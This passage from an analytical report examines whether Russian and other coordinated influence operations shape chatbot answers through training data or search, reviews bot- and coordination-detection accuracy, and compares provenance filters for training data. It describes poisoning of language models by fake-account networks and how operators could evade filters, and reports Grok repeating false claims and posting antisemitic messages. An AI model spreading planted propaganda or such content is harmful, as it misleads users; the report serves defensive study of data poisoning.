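Scoring matters as much as the choice of prompts. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing up answers that endorsed a claim with answers that repeated it but flagged it as disinformation, and they note that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or coding rules. Without those, outsiders can't tell how much of the 33% comes from answers that flagged the claim.

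In GDI's more recent test, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its answers on data-void subjects, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. But Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers, or about 20% of all its answers on these subjects. Mistral did so in 48%, or about 34% of all its answers.

NewsGuard changed how it counted failures between March and May. *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a 24% failure rate on Pravda claims, counting non-responses as failures. Counted that way, the March rate would have been about 52%. If the claims were equally difficult, the failure rate more than halved in two months. That is very little time for ten companies to pretrain new models, so changes to search or instructions are a likelier explanation.

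Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations across all kinds of prompts. Instead, 14 of the 34 citations came from NewsGuard's specific prompts, 20 from prompts on obscure details, and none from those on widely debunked claims. This pattern is good evidence that data voids matter, but weak evidence against grooming, because an operation should also have most effect where little genuine text competes with it. A chatbot relies on a Pravda article because it finds little else on the topic, but the article is there because of the operation. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but think Pravda doesn't, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately.

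Counting citations also can't detect influence through training, because a model can repeat a claim it learned from its training data without citing a source. Claims can also persist after the Pravda links disappear. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories, citing other Russian sources. GDI got a similar result when it blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches. The number of answers using those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one, but how often Claude agreed with the claims did not clearly change.

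NewsGuard's result shows that a determined or credulous user could fairly often get false claims from chatbots in early 2025. The study by Alyukov and colleagues suggests that such claims were much rarer with their prompts and varied by subject. Neither tested the models with search off, so neither shows whether Pravda text had changed any model's weights. At least one of NewsGuard's examples, the Jepp Hansen story, almost certainly came from search, because it appeared after a Russian attack on 17 January 2025 and chatbots were repeating it within months.

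### False stories that chatbots found in 2026

Timing is even clearer evidence in a case from the American midterm elections. On 20 October 2026, a video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, and that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation the next morning. No company trains and releases a new model overnight, so the chatbots must have found the claim through search. AI Overview's citations did not mention the accusation, which again shows that links are an unreliable guide to an answer's origin.

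The other main case of 2026 concerns the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that researchers questioned five language models in three languages, and all five cited the outlet favourably. The researchers judged that 16.6% of the answers could serve Russian propaganda. In September, Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots gave users access to content from sanctioned Russian state media, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

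These citations also suggest that the chatbots found recent material through search, since that is how they usually get the pages they cite. The evidence is less conclusive than in the Talarico case, because a model can also name an organisation from memory. Repeating the questions with search turned off would settle whether the answers depended on it.

Search can also protect users from propaganda. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with internet access, including Grok, 30 questions about 15 false narratives. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. By a looser standard, the chatbots challenged false claims more often than ordinary search results did. All 15 narratives had first appeared in December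 2025 or later, so the chatbots probably found many of the corrections online.

### What Grok's record shows

Posts on X can reach Grok's answers through training, search, and the thread in which someone asks it a question. A fake account could therefore influence a reply without affecting the model's weights.

Two of Grok's serious public failures in 2025 followed changes to its instructions. In May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its system prompt. In July it posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) quotes a New York Times report of xAI's explanation that Grok had outdated instructions to be "maximally based", not to fear offending "politically correct" people, and to mimic the tone of X users' posts.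 According to xAI, this made Grok mirror those users too closely.

According to the explanation, posts on X influenced Grok as text in its context, not as training data. Training must have given Grok the ability to write antisemitic posts, and some of that ability may have come from posts on X. But the internet has plenty of other antisemitic text, and nothing in the episode points to coordinated accounts.

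Also in July, the AI researcher Simon Willison asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and found that it searched X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject before answering. An answer based on those posts would reflect the opinions of Musk, who owns the platform, regardless of how many fake accounts had posted about Gaza.

Musk was also openly trying to change Grok's politics. When a user complained that the latest version accepted that human activity drives climate change, Musk replied that it was difficult to make Grok less left-wing without pushing it to the opposite extreme. The developer could therefore have deliberately caused a later shift to the right.

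Studies of Grok's answers don't show what causes its political tilt. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 52% of Grok's answers about elections contained a factual error, compared with almost 36% for the four chatbots together. Biased answers from Grok mostly favoured the political right, while those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left. Grok's tilt might come from genuine X users, inauthentic accounts, post-training, instructions or search. Comparing it with other companies' chatbots can't separate these causes, because the companies differ in all of them.

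ISD's results relate more closely to X. Euronews (2025) reports that Grok cited the most Russian sources in response to neutral questions and sometimes linked to X posts by journalists from RT. Those links show that posts on X reach Grok's answers. But the posts came from employees of a known state broadcaster rather than fake accounts, and the links are evidence that Grok found the posts through search, not that it was trained on them.

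In Lin and Blachez's test, Grok repeated false claims twice as often in Mandarin as in English. They list the version as Grok-2, which Alyukov and colleagues had tested 15 months earlier. Unless that listing is out of date, the result is weak evidence about the models that SpacexAI trained in 2026.

### Data that would settle the matter

SpacexAI has the training data and, through X, records of which accounts the platform suspended and why. It could count how many posts from a known network, such as the one X exposed in August 2026, are in the training set, including near-copies. It would also need to count the genuine texts on the same subjects. If none of the network's posts are there, the company can rule out a direct effect from that network on the weights.

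If the training data contains the network's posts, the company could measure their effect by training two smaller models, one with those posts and one with ordinary posts in their place, and comparing the answers they give without search. Starting from a saved checkpoint and repeating only the last part of training would take less computing, but it would miss the effect of any posts used earlier in training.

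To explain a particular answer on X, an auditor would also need the instructions Grok had at the time, any search results and the thread it was replying to. Outside auditors could check all of this under confidentiality, so SpacexAI would not have to publish users' posts. A developer can also disclose some of its checks without an audit. *TildeOpen LLM* states that filtering covered the Pravda network and other domains sanctioned under EU law, whereas SpacexAI's training summaries don't mention any check on who was behind the posts.

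## How well coordinated accounts can be detected

Someone has to work out which accounts belong to a network before a developer can count or remove its posts. One approach is an account classifier, which scores each account separately. Another is coordination detection, which compares accounts and looks for groups that behave too similarly to be independent.

### Scoring one account at a time

The best-known classifier is Botometer, which Shao and colleagues used in their study of low-credibility links. It turns an account's profile and recent posts into more than 1,000 numbers, called features. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) lists six kinds: profile, friends, network, timing, language and sentiment. Examples include the account's age, the length of its name and the number of adjectives in its tweets.

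Botometer's developers describe how it works in *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023). The features go into a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each ask a series of yes-or-no questions and then vote "bot" or "human". In early versions, the score was simply the share of trees that voted "bot". Many users took a score of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance that the account was a bot, which was wrong. Version 3 therefore added an actual probability, using Bayes' rule:

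$$P(\text{bot} \mid S) = P(\text{bot}) \times \frac{P(S \mid \text{bot})}{P(S)}$$

Here $S$ is the score and $P(\text{bot})$ is the share of bots among all accounts. The developers set that share at 15%, the upper end of a 2017 estimate for Twitter. If bots are rarer than that among the accounts someone is checking, the probabilities will be too high.

Version 4 has a separate forest for each kind of bot, because bots differ from each other more than people do. For instance, fake followers stand out by how many accounts they follow, and spammers more by their language.

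Botometer looks for automation, not deception, so it can miss fake accounts that people run by hand.

### Looking for groups that act together

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method for finding coordinated accounts. In one of their five case studies, they looked for groups spreading the same messages about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in the Syrian civil war. The method had four steps:

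1. Choose a behaviour that independent users would rarely share. Here it was retweeting the same tweets. The researchers left out accounts with fewer than ten retweets, because they provided too little evidence.
2. Link each account to the tweets it retweeted, giving more weight to tweets that few others retweeted.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the strongest 0.5% of the links between accounts. Any accounts that are still connected, directly or through others, form a suspicious group.

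In the usual version of the weighting in step 2, the weight of tweet $t$ for account $a$ is

$$w_{a,t} = n_{a,t} \times \ln\frac{N}{N_t}$$

where $n_{a,t}$ is how often the account retweeted it, $N$ is the number of accounts and $N_t$ is the number that retweeted it. The dataset had 11,669 accounts. A tweet that 5,000 of them retweeted would get a weight of 0.85, and one that only five retweeted would get 7.8. The similarity in step 3 is then

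$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_t w_{a,t}\, w_{b,t}}{\sqrt{\sum_t w_{a,t}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t w_{b,t}^2}}$$

which is 0 for two accounts with no retweets in common and 1 for two with identical retweets. The method found groups on both sides, some defending the White Helmets and others attacking them.

Detection can also use behaviours other than retweeting. Pacheco and colleagues found 315 accounts that shared the same images of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. One group of these accounts supported the protests and two opposed them. In another case, six accounts took turns using seven usernames, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and seemed to be raising money from both sides. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes tools that link accounts that post the same text or web address, reply to the same tweet, or retweet something within ten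 seconds of its appearance.

This approach can find accounts that a bot detector would miss. Most of the coordinated accounts scored like humans in two of the three case studies for which Pacheco and colleagues had bot scores.

Keeping the strongest 0.5% of links always leaves some links, even when no accounts are coordinating. Pacheco and colleagues suggest shuffling the data at random to see how much similarity arises by chance, but they leave that for later work.

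Coordination also doesn't show that accounts are fake. When Pacheco and colleagues compared hashtags on one day in October 2018, the largest group they found had 404 accounts. All of them had tweeted through "Backfire Trump", an app that sent Donald Trump a message whenever someone died from gun violence. The app posted on behalf of its users, so the accounts probably belonged to real campaigners.

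*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) concludes that researchers can detect coordination well but have had only limited success in telling whether it is authentic. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reports that a classifier reliably separated known kinds of campaign from ordinary coordination but did worse on new campaigns and on legitimate communities.

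### What only the platform can see

Researchers outside the platform can see only what accounts make public. The platform can also record each account's devices and network addresses, the phone number or email address linked to it, and the card used to pay for a subscription or an advertisement. If fifty accounts post about different subjects at different times but log in from the same phone, the platform can connect them even though outsiders would have no reason to.

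Evidence that accounts share a network address or a computer is strong but can still mislead. Thousands of unconnected people may share a network address at a university, and a public relations agency may openly manage many clients' accounts from one computer.

Nobody outside the platforms knows how accurate their detection is. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, point out that platforms keep their removal systems secret and may have reasons to misstate how common bots are. The NATO centre's experiment gives some idea of how many cheap fake accounts X catches, but not of how many genuine users it suspends by mistake.

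### Accuracy on unfamiliar accounts

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as an AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Detectors are usually tested on accounts from the same collections as their training data, and they do very well on these tests. Early versions of Botometer had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.94, and *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) reports 0.97 for a later version. When Yang and colleagues trained random forests on one collection and tested them on another, many did much worse, and some scored below 0.5.

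Hays and colleagues found a likely reason when they examined popular test sets. One or a few simple questions could often separate the bots from the humans. In one set, asking whether an account had used the word "earthquake" gave 98% accuracy. That set's human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters. In another, asking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, only five points below the best published model. Its creators had started from well-known users and automatically labelled every verified account as human.

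A detector can learn such quirks without learning much about bots. To test this, Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on nine of ten datasets and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each dataset. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans labeled correctly. Random guessing gives 0.5. The forest scored between 0.52 and 0.62 on seven of the datasets. It scored 0.77 to 0.84 on the other three, but those shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. The forest used at most four features, such as the numbers of followers and tweets, so a detector with more information might do better.

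The labels used to train detectors are another source of error. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) criticises Botometer's training data for combining samples based on very different ideas of what a bot is. People are also poor judges. Ng and Carley cite a study in which security students did about as well as chance at identifying bots, and Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to call an account a bot if they disagree with it.

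Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, avoided most of these doubts by choosing easy cases. They ran version 3 of Botometer every day for three months on accounts that included American and German members of parliament and bots, most of which identified themselves as bots. Botometer's AUC was 0.93 for separating the bots from the American politicians, but only 0.77 for the German ones. The scores were also unstable, and at a threshold used in earlier research, 27% of the bots in the main group were classified as bots on at least one day and as humans on another. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser say that version 4 performs better overall but still lacks adequate training data in languages other than English.

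Researchers often test coordination detection on data that Twitter released about campaigns it had identified. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) notes that this can make a method look worse than it is, because flagging an account in a campaign that Twitter never found counts as a false alarm. These tests could also make a method look better than it is if Twitter mostly found clumsy campaigns, since the method may still miss careful ones.

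### Accounts run by language models

Language models can remove the awkward, repetitive wording that used to give many bots away. To build a detector for such accounts, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had language models imitate real users of Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. They trained classifiers to tell the imitations from what those users had really written, then tested them on Fox8-23, a collection of real Twitter accounts that none of the detectors had trained on. The table gives the AUC:

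| Detectors | Single posts, the researchers' data | Single posts, Fox8-23 | Whole accounts, Fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five existing detectors | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.54 to 0.62 | 0.67 to 0.86 |
| Three best new classifiers | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.71 to 0.72 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

Even the best classifier was often wrong about a single unfamiliar post. To score a whole account, the researchers averaged the scores of its posts, which cancelled out many of the errors. One classifier reached about 0.97 with only 20 posts per account. This is encouraging for developers, who usually have many posts from each account.

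Today's accounts are probably harder to detect than those in Fox8-23, a 2023 collection of bots that were found because their own posts revealed them to be bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues found text from larger models harder to detect, and they warn that their classifiers may struggle with more advanced bots.

Detectors can also ignore the text and use account details. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared two detectors on 2,432 old Twitter accounts. The detector that used account details such as age, followers and verification had an AUC of 0.977, while the one that used the account's description and one tweet had an AUC of 0.830. When Katyal rewrote the bots' tweets to look more human, the text detector got worse but the account-details detector did not.

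That last result was inevitable, because the account-details detector did not use the tweets. The 0.977 may also depend heavily on the dataset. Twitter had verified 46% of the dataset's human accounts but only 1% of its bots, and the humans had a geometric mean of nearly 10,000 followers. Many of them must have been prominent people, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise celebrities. A badge is also weaker evidence that an account is human than it used to be, because X now sells verification.

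When coordinated accounts word their posts differently, the timing of their activity may still help reveal them. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) measures how repetitive an account's sequence of posts, reposts and replies is by how much it can be compressed. Automated accounts often repeat the same patterns, so their sequences compress more. Accounts can also be linked if they keep sharing the same web addresses or replying to the same people.

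Even when a detector correctly identifies a post as machine-written, the account may not be fake, because real people also use chatbots to translate posts or correct their grammar.

### What outsiders can no longer check

Most research on bots used Twitter because its data was easy to get. According to *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023), anyone could once collect up to two million recent tweets a month for free, and research institutions could get unlimited tweets from the full archive. In February 2023 Twitter introduced a basic tier at $200 a month for 15,000 tweets. At that rate, collecting as many tweets as the Internet Research Agency posted would take 50 years and cost $120,000.

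Data on who follows whom, which many detectors use, costs even more. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports that only X's enterprise tier, which starts at $42,000 a month, is advertised as including it.

*Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) concludes that nobody can reliably verify a detector's performance without current data from X. Researchers still have old datasets, although the review says Twitter threatened to sue those who did not delete theirs. Researchers also can't test a detector on the data-centre network that X exposed in August 2026, because X did not list the accounts.

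Access to platform data may improve in Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to share data with researchers, but *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), based on interviews with researchers, found that many still could not get the data they needed. Some feared that platforms would reject projects that might pressure them to change. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X for breaking the act. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will screen applications faster, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop banning them from scraping public posts.

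The Commission accepted the plan on 16 July 2026, and X has six months to carry it out. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit arrangements. X is also contesting the €120 million fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining the challenge. Even if X carries out the plan in full, researchers will get only public data, not the records of devices, network addresses and payments that would show who runs an account.

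### Why most flagged accounts can be genuine

A detector with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose that 1% of accounts belong to operations, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Among 100,000 accounts, 1,000 belong to operations and the detector catches 800 of them. It also flags 1,980 of the 99,000 genuine accounts. The share of flagged accounts that are inauthentic is therefore

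$$\frac{800}{800 + 1{,}980} \approx 29\%.$$

The result depends heavily on how common the inauthentic accounts are. With the same detector:

| Accounts that belong to operations | Accounts flagged per 100,000 | Flagged accounts that are inauthentic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,078 | 4% |
| 1% | 2,780 | 29% |
| 5% | 5,900 | 68% |
| 15% | 13,700 | 88% |

AUC stays the same however rare bots are, so it does not show that many flagged accounts can be human when bots are rare. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on data resampled so that 15% of accounts were bots. At the threshold from earlier research, 41% of the flagged accounts were human, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 2.5% of humans. If only 1% of accounts were bots and the error rates stayed the same, about 92% of the flagged accounts would be human.

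Requiring a second kind of evidence can greatly reduce the number of genuine accounts flagged by mistake. If a second detector had the same error rates as the one in the example and made its mistakes independently, both would flag 640 inauthentic accounts and about 40 genuine ones, so 94% of the accounts flagged by both would be inauthentic. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because both detectors may flag an unusual but genuine account. The platform's private records are useful as the second kind of evidence because they are so different from an account's posts.

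### Suspending accounts and leaving out posts

If X suspended everyone the detector flagged, about 71% of the people and organisations suspended would be innocent. They could lose their contacts, audience and sometimes income. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their classifiers for automatic bans and that a person should review any punishment.

Leaving a genuine user's posts out of training data does much less harm than suspending their account, and the user will probably never notice. The developer can also put the posts back before the next training run. The loss to training depends on how much genuine text the filter removes, not on the share of flagged accounts that are genuine. If all accounts post equally often, the detector in the example removes 80% of the operations' text and only 2% of everyone else's. That may be worthwhile for a developer with more text than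 it needs.

If operations are rarer and only 0.1% of accounts belong to them, the detector flags about 25 genuine accounts for every inauthentic one. Suspending accounts on that basis would be indefensible. Removing the flagged accounts' text from the training data would still lose only 2% of the genuine text, although there would be less propaganda to remove.

### Who bears the errors

A filter that wrongly removes 2% of genuine users overall can remove a much larger share of some groups. Suppose that 2% of genuine users write in a particular dialect. If the filter removed 30% of them and 1.4% of the other genuine users, its overall error rate would still be about 2%. The model would then have less text from which to learn that dialect.

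Language made a large difference in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test. At the same threshold, Botometer's results imply that it wrongly flagged more than 5% of the German politicians. The researchers manually checked 27 wrongly flagged politicians and found signs of automation in only one, who had set Facebook posts to appear on Twitter too. Most of the others had hardly tweeted, so people who rarely post may also be more likely to be wrongly flagged.

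Detectors of machine-written text have similar gaps. Trokhymovych and colleagues' best classifiers had an AUC above 0.9 in 16 languages, but only 0.70 to 0.73 in Chinese. The researchers did not measure errors for people writing in a second language, who may be especially likely to have a chatbot correct their posts. Those corrections would make their text look machine-written.

Coordination detection is more likely to flag activists and fan groups than other genuine users. Fans who agree to post the same hashtags at the same time to promote an album can look like a network of fake accounts, and so can protesters who share the same photographs.

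Wrongly removing genuine accounts could also slant the model. If an operation campaigns against data centres, the genuine accounts most likely to resemble it are those of residents who oppose them. Suppose that genuine posts are evenly split and a filter wrongly removes a fifth of the posts against data centres but none of those in favour. The share of genuine posts against them then falls from 50% to 44%, a shift in the opposite direction to the operation. A developer can check for this by measuring false alarms separately for each language and each side of an argument, using accounts that it knows to be genuine.

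## Which provenance filters help

A provenance filter judges posts by their origin, so it doesn't have to recognise propaganda. If it keeps a fraction $p_o$ of an operation's posts and a fraction $p_g$ of everyone else's, the operation's share of the posts changes from $v$ to

$$v' = \frac{v\,p_o}{v\,p_o + (1-v)\,p_g}.$$

The operation in the worked estimate wrote 0.143% of X's posts. A filter that removes 80% of those posts and almost nothing else cuts the share fivefold, to about 0.03%. The estimated shift in the base model falls only from 18 points to 12, because the shift is not very sensitive to the share at these levels.

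The same filter helps more if the shift depends on the operation's share of posts on its topic. In a local dispute that attracts 350,000 genuine posts a day, the filter cuts that share from 59% to 22%. If results from the experiment that trained models on mixtures of true and false statements carry over, this would reduce the affected answers from about one in three to about one in seven.

### Using less of the platform

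The simplest option is to cap X's share of the training tokens, which requires no information about accounts. Lowering the share from 5% to 1% cuts the dose by 80%, as much as removing 80% of the operation's posts would. But it also removes 80% of genuine posts, so the operation's share of the remaining posts stays at 0.143%.

A cap works best on subjects that other sources cover. If the rest of the training text discusses the local dispute as often as X does, the operation's share of all text about it falls from 6.7% to 1.4%. If people discuss it only on X, the share stays at 59%.

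*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) removed one source at a time from The Pile and tested the resulting models on 27 question-answering tasks. The best models used every source, and variety mattered more than quality or size. A cap that keeps some X posts should therefore hurt performance less than dropping the platform completely.

Caps are probably most useful for updates, where recent posts can make up much of the text. If X supplied half of an update, the operation's dose would be 0.07%, and capping X at 5% would bring it back to 0.007%.

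### Waiting for suspensions

A developer can also leave out posts by accounts that the platform later suspends. This means waiting a few months before training on new posts, so that the platform has time to find these accounts. The developer also has to delete suspended accounts' posts from copies it made earlier.

How much a provenance filter removes depends on the operation. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated accounts that wrote mostly in Chinese but appeared in the stream of posts X classifies as Japanese. When they checked, X had suspended 96.8% of them, including every account that mainly posted political claims. The median account's first and last posts were 1.8 days apart, although the data would exclude posts X classified as another language.

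These were crude accounts that repeated the same text. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022) examined 1,884 other accounts that coordinated to like and unlike tweets that were later deleted. Twitter had suspended only 20.1% of these accounts.

The length of the delay matters too. *How does Twitter account moderation work?* (Pierri, Luceri and colleagues, 2022) found that Twitter suspended new accounts sooner than old ones, and that busier accounts generally lasted longer. It cites earlier work on more than two million suspended accounts, over 60% of which had been active for more than two years. A three-month delay would miss many accounts like those, which have also had the most time to post.

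Filtering out suspended accounts also removes some genuine text. X had suspended 22% of the Chinese-language accounts that Ichikawa and colleagues did not consider coordinated. Some of these were probably spammers, but X doesn't publish its reasons. A developer that relies on suspensions therefore adopts the platform's moderation policy, including any political bias in it. Waiting for suspensions is less of a problem for Grok than for most models, because Grok can search X for recent events.

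SpacexAI could easily apply this filter. It already excludes posts by users who have opted out, so it must have a way to link training text to account settings.

### Removing coordinated groups

Developers don't have to wait for the platform if they can find coordinated accounts themselves. Ichikawa and colleagues counted a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of them had posted it more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts.

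After the researchers stripped out emoji, links, usernames and spaces, the most common text appeared in 65.6 million posts. Only 2,327 of those posts had matched exactly before the clean-up, so software that removes only exact copies would have kept nearly all of them.

After the clean-up, the accounts' 495 million posts contained just 545,291 different texts. Deduplicating the cleaned text would therefore remove almost as much as deleting the accounts, without anyone having to judge who runs them.

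Removing these accounts would take out little political content, because only 0.038% of their posts, or about 188,000, made political claims. Most of the rest were good wishes, fragments with no message, and advertisements for ways to make money. Ichikawa and colleagues point out that the rule also misses operations that use a language model to vary their wording.

When flooding is concentrated in a few discussions, a filter can remove it and keep most posts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, excluded discussions with too many duplicate comments or too few different authors. This removed 0.8% of the posts but about half of the stored comments.

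On an ordinary platform, it is harder to judge how many genuine accounts a filter would remove. In a single month, the rule for repeated text flagged 63% of the Chinese-language accounts and 10.7% of the Japanese-language ones. Deleting a tenth of the Japanese-language accounts would remove a lot of data, some of which may come from people who post the same greeting every morning. Methods based on shared links or reposts can catch operations that vary their wording, but they are more likely to flag activists and fans.

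### Limiting what one account can contribute

Instead of deciding which accounts are fake, a developer can limit how much any account contributes. If account $i$ wrote $n_i$ posts and the limit is $c$, each of its posts gets the weight

$$w_i = \min\left(1, \frac{c}{n_i}\right).$$

The developer would keep a random selection of the account's posts. This needs only an account number and works even against operations that nobody has detected.

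In the most extreme version, every account has the same total weight. If X has 550 million accounts and all of them post, the operation's 10,000 accounts make up 0.0018% of the total, about one-eightieth of its share of posts. But many users only read. If only a fifth of the accounts post, the operation's share is 0.009%, about one-sixteenth of its share of posts.

Weighting accounts equally would also waste most of the genuine text. If the developer keeps one post per account, 550 million accounts supply about 19 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the original text posted on X in a year. A journalist or specialist who posts every day would count no more than someone who posted once.

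A limit of one post per account per day is more practical and would cut the operation's daily output from 500,000 posts to 10,000. Even if the limit also removed half of all genuine posts, the operation's share would fall 25-fold, to 0.006%.

The operator's obvious response is to use more accounts. With 200,000, the size of the network that X exposed in August, the operation's share under equal weighting rises to 0.036%, and with about 786,000 it returns to 0.143%. Buying 786,000 accounts would cost around €10,000 at the NATO centre's price for fake X accounts, although the operator would also have to replace the ones that X suspends.

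Limiting the combined weight of linked accounts reduces a coordinated operation's influence. If the developer links 5,000 of an operation's 10,000 accounts and gives them the combined weight of one account, the operation loses about half its influence. Mistakes do less damage than they would if the developer deleted linked accounts, because a fan club mistaken for a coordinated operation still contributes some text.

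The table compares these filters for the example operation:

| Filter | Operation's share of posts | Dose | Shift in base model (points) | Share of posts on the local dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143% | 0.0071% | 18 | 59% |
| X capped at 1% of training tokens | 0.143% | 0.0014% | 12 | 59% |
| 20% of the operation's posts removed | 0.114% | 0.0057% | 17 | 53% |
| 80% removed | 0.029% | 0.0014% | 12 | 22% |
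| 97% removed | 0.004% | 0.0002% | 2 to 6 | 4% |
| One post per account per day | 0.006% | 0.0003% | 3 to 7 | 5% |
| All accounts weighted equally | 0.002% | 0.0001% | 1 to 3 | 2% |
| Equal weights, but 200,000 accounts | 0.036% | 0.0018% | 13 | 27% |

In every row except the one for the cap, X stays at 5% of the training tokens, so other X posts replace whatever the filter removes. The shifts are for base models and come from the same small models as the worked estimate. Post-training may already reduce the unfiltered shift to between zero and 3 points.

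### Account age, payment and proof of personhood

Since buying accounts defeats equal weighting, a developer might count only accounts that are hard to obtain in bulk.

Account age is the easiest filter to apply, because the platform records when each account was created. The coordinated accounts that Ichikawa and colleagues found had a median age of 237 days, compared with 824 for other Chinese-language accounts. Figures from Pierri and colleagues help estimate how many legitimate accounts an age filter would remove. They collected tweets about Russia's invasion of Ukraine for about nine weeks in 2022, and 5.75% of the accounts in the data were created in those weeks. Twitter soon suspended 14% of these new accounts, and those made up 42% of all the accounts it suspended.

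Excluding new accounts would therefore have caught 42% of the suspended accounts, but for each one caught, it would also have excluded six that Twitter had not suspended. In similar data on the French presidential election, it would have caught 28.5% of the suspended accounts and excluded about ten others for each one caught. These ratios are for accounts, so the loss of text could be smaller if new users post less.

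A minimum account age doesn't filter out accounts that an operator registered long ago. X's former head of product estimated that the Chinese government had a pool of 5 to 10 million old accounts. The rule also excludes people who have just joined, though a developer can add their posts later if X hasn't suspended their accounts by then.

Charging for accounts makes each one more expensive to run, but a filter that keeps only paid accounts would exclude everyone who uses X for free. Some operators may be willing to pay because X shares revenue with popular accounts. In November 2024, X began basing those payouts on engagement from paying subscribers, and coordinated posting in Ichikawa and colleagues' data surged within days. The coordinated accounts mentioned the payout scheme about seven times as often as other Chinese-language accounts. The researchers call the link tentative, partly because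 a change in how X classified posts could also have produced the surge.

Proof of personhood is evidence that a real person is behind an account. In October 2026, X introduced a liveness check to test whether humans run suspicious profiles, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*. Only flagged accounts have to take it, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026), so the check provides no evidence about accounts that X never flags.

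A liveness check shows that someone is present, but one employee could pass it for a hundred accounts. Preventing that requires limiting each person to one credential. World, which sells biometric proof that a user is human, combines liveness checks with cryptographic credentials, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). In July its foundation raised $52 million to expand the system across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign, according to *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026).

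If X linked every account to such a credential, equal weighting would be much harder to defeat. An operation with 500 employees could have 500 accounts, or 0.00009% of 550 million. It could still pay other people for access to their accounts, and a government could tell its officials to post, as China's does. Proof of personhood establishes only that a writer exists, so it would not show whether the opinions posted were the writer's own.

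Requiring a credential would exclude nearly everyone until most users have one. Dissidents may also have good reason not to give biometric data to any company. Giving verified accounts somewhat more weight is safer than dropping unverified ones.

### Country labels

Since November 2025, X has shown the country or region where it believes an account is based. A label that contradicts an account's claimed identity is evidence of deception, for example when it places a "Texas mother" on another continent.

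The label misses domestic operations, and foreign ones that hide their location or hire local people. It also makes legitimate users look suspicious. Emigrants write about the politics of countries they have left, and people in China need a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to reach X. Filtering out foreigners' posts about American politics would remove a lot of legitimate comment. The label is more useful as one input when deciding whether accounts belong to the same group.

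### Filtering crawled web pages

Developers that only crawl the web don't have suspension records, login data or country labels for most of what they collect. Graf and colleagues propose three filters for these developers.

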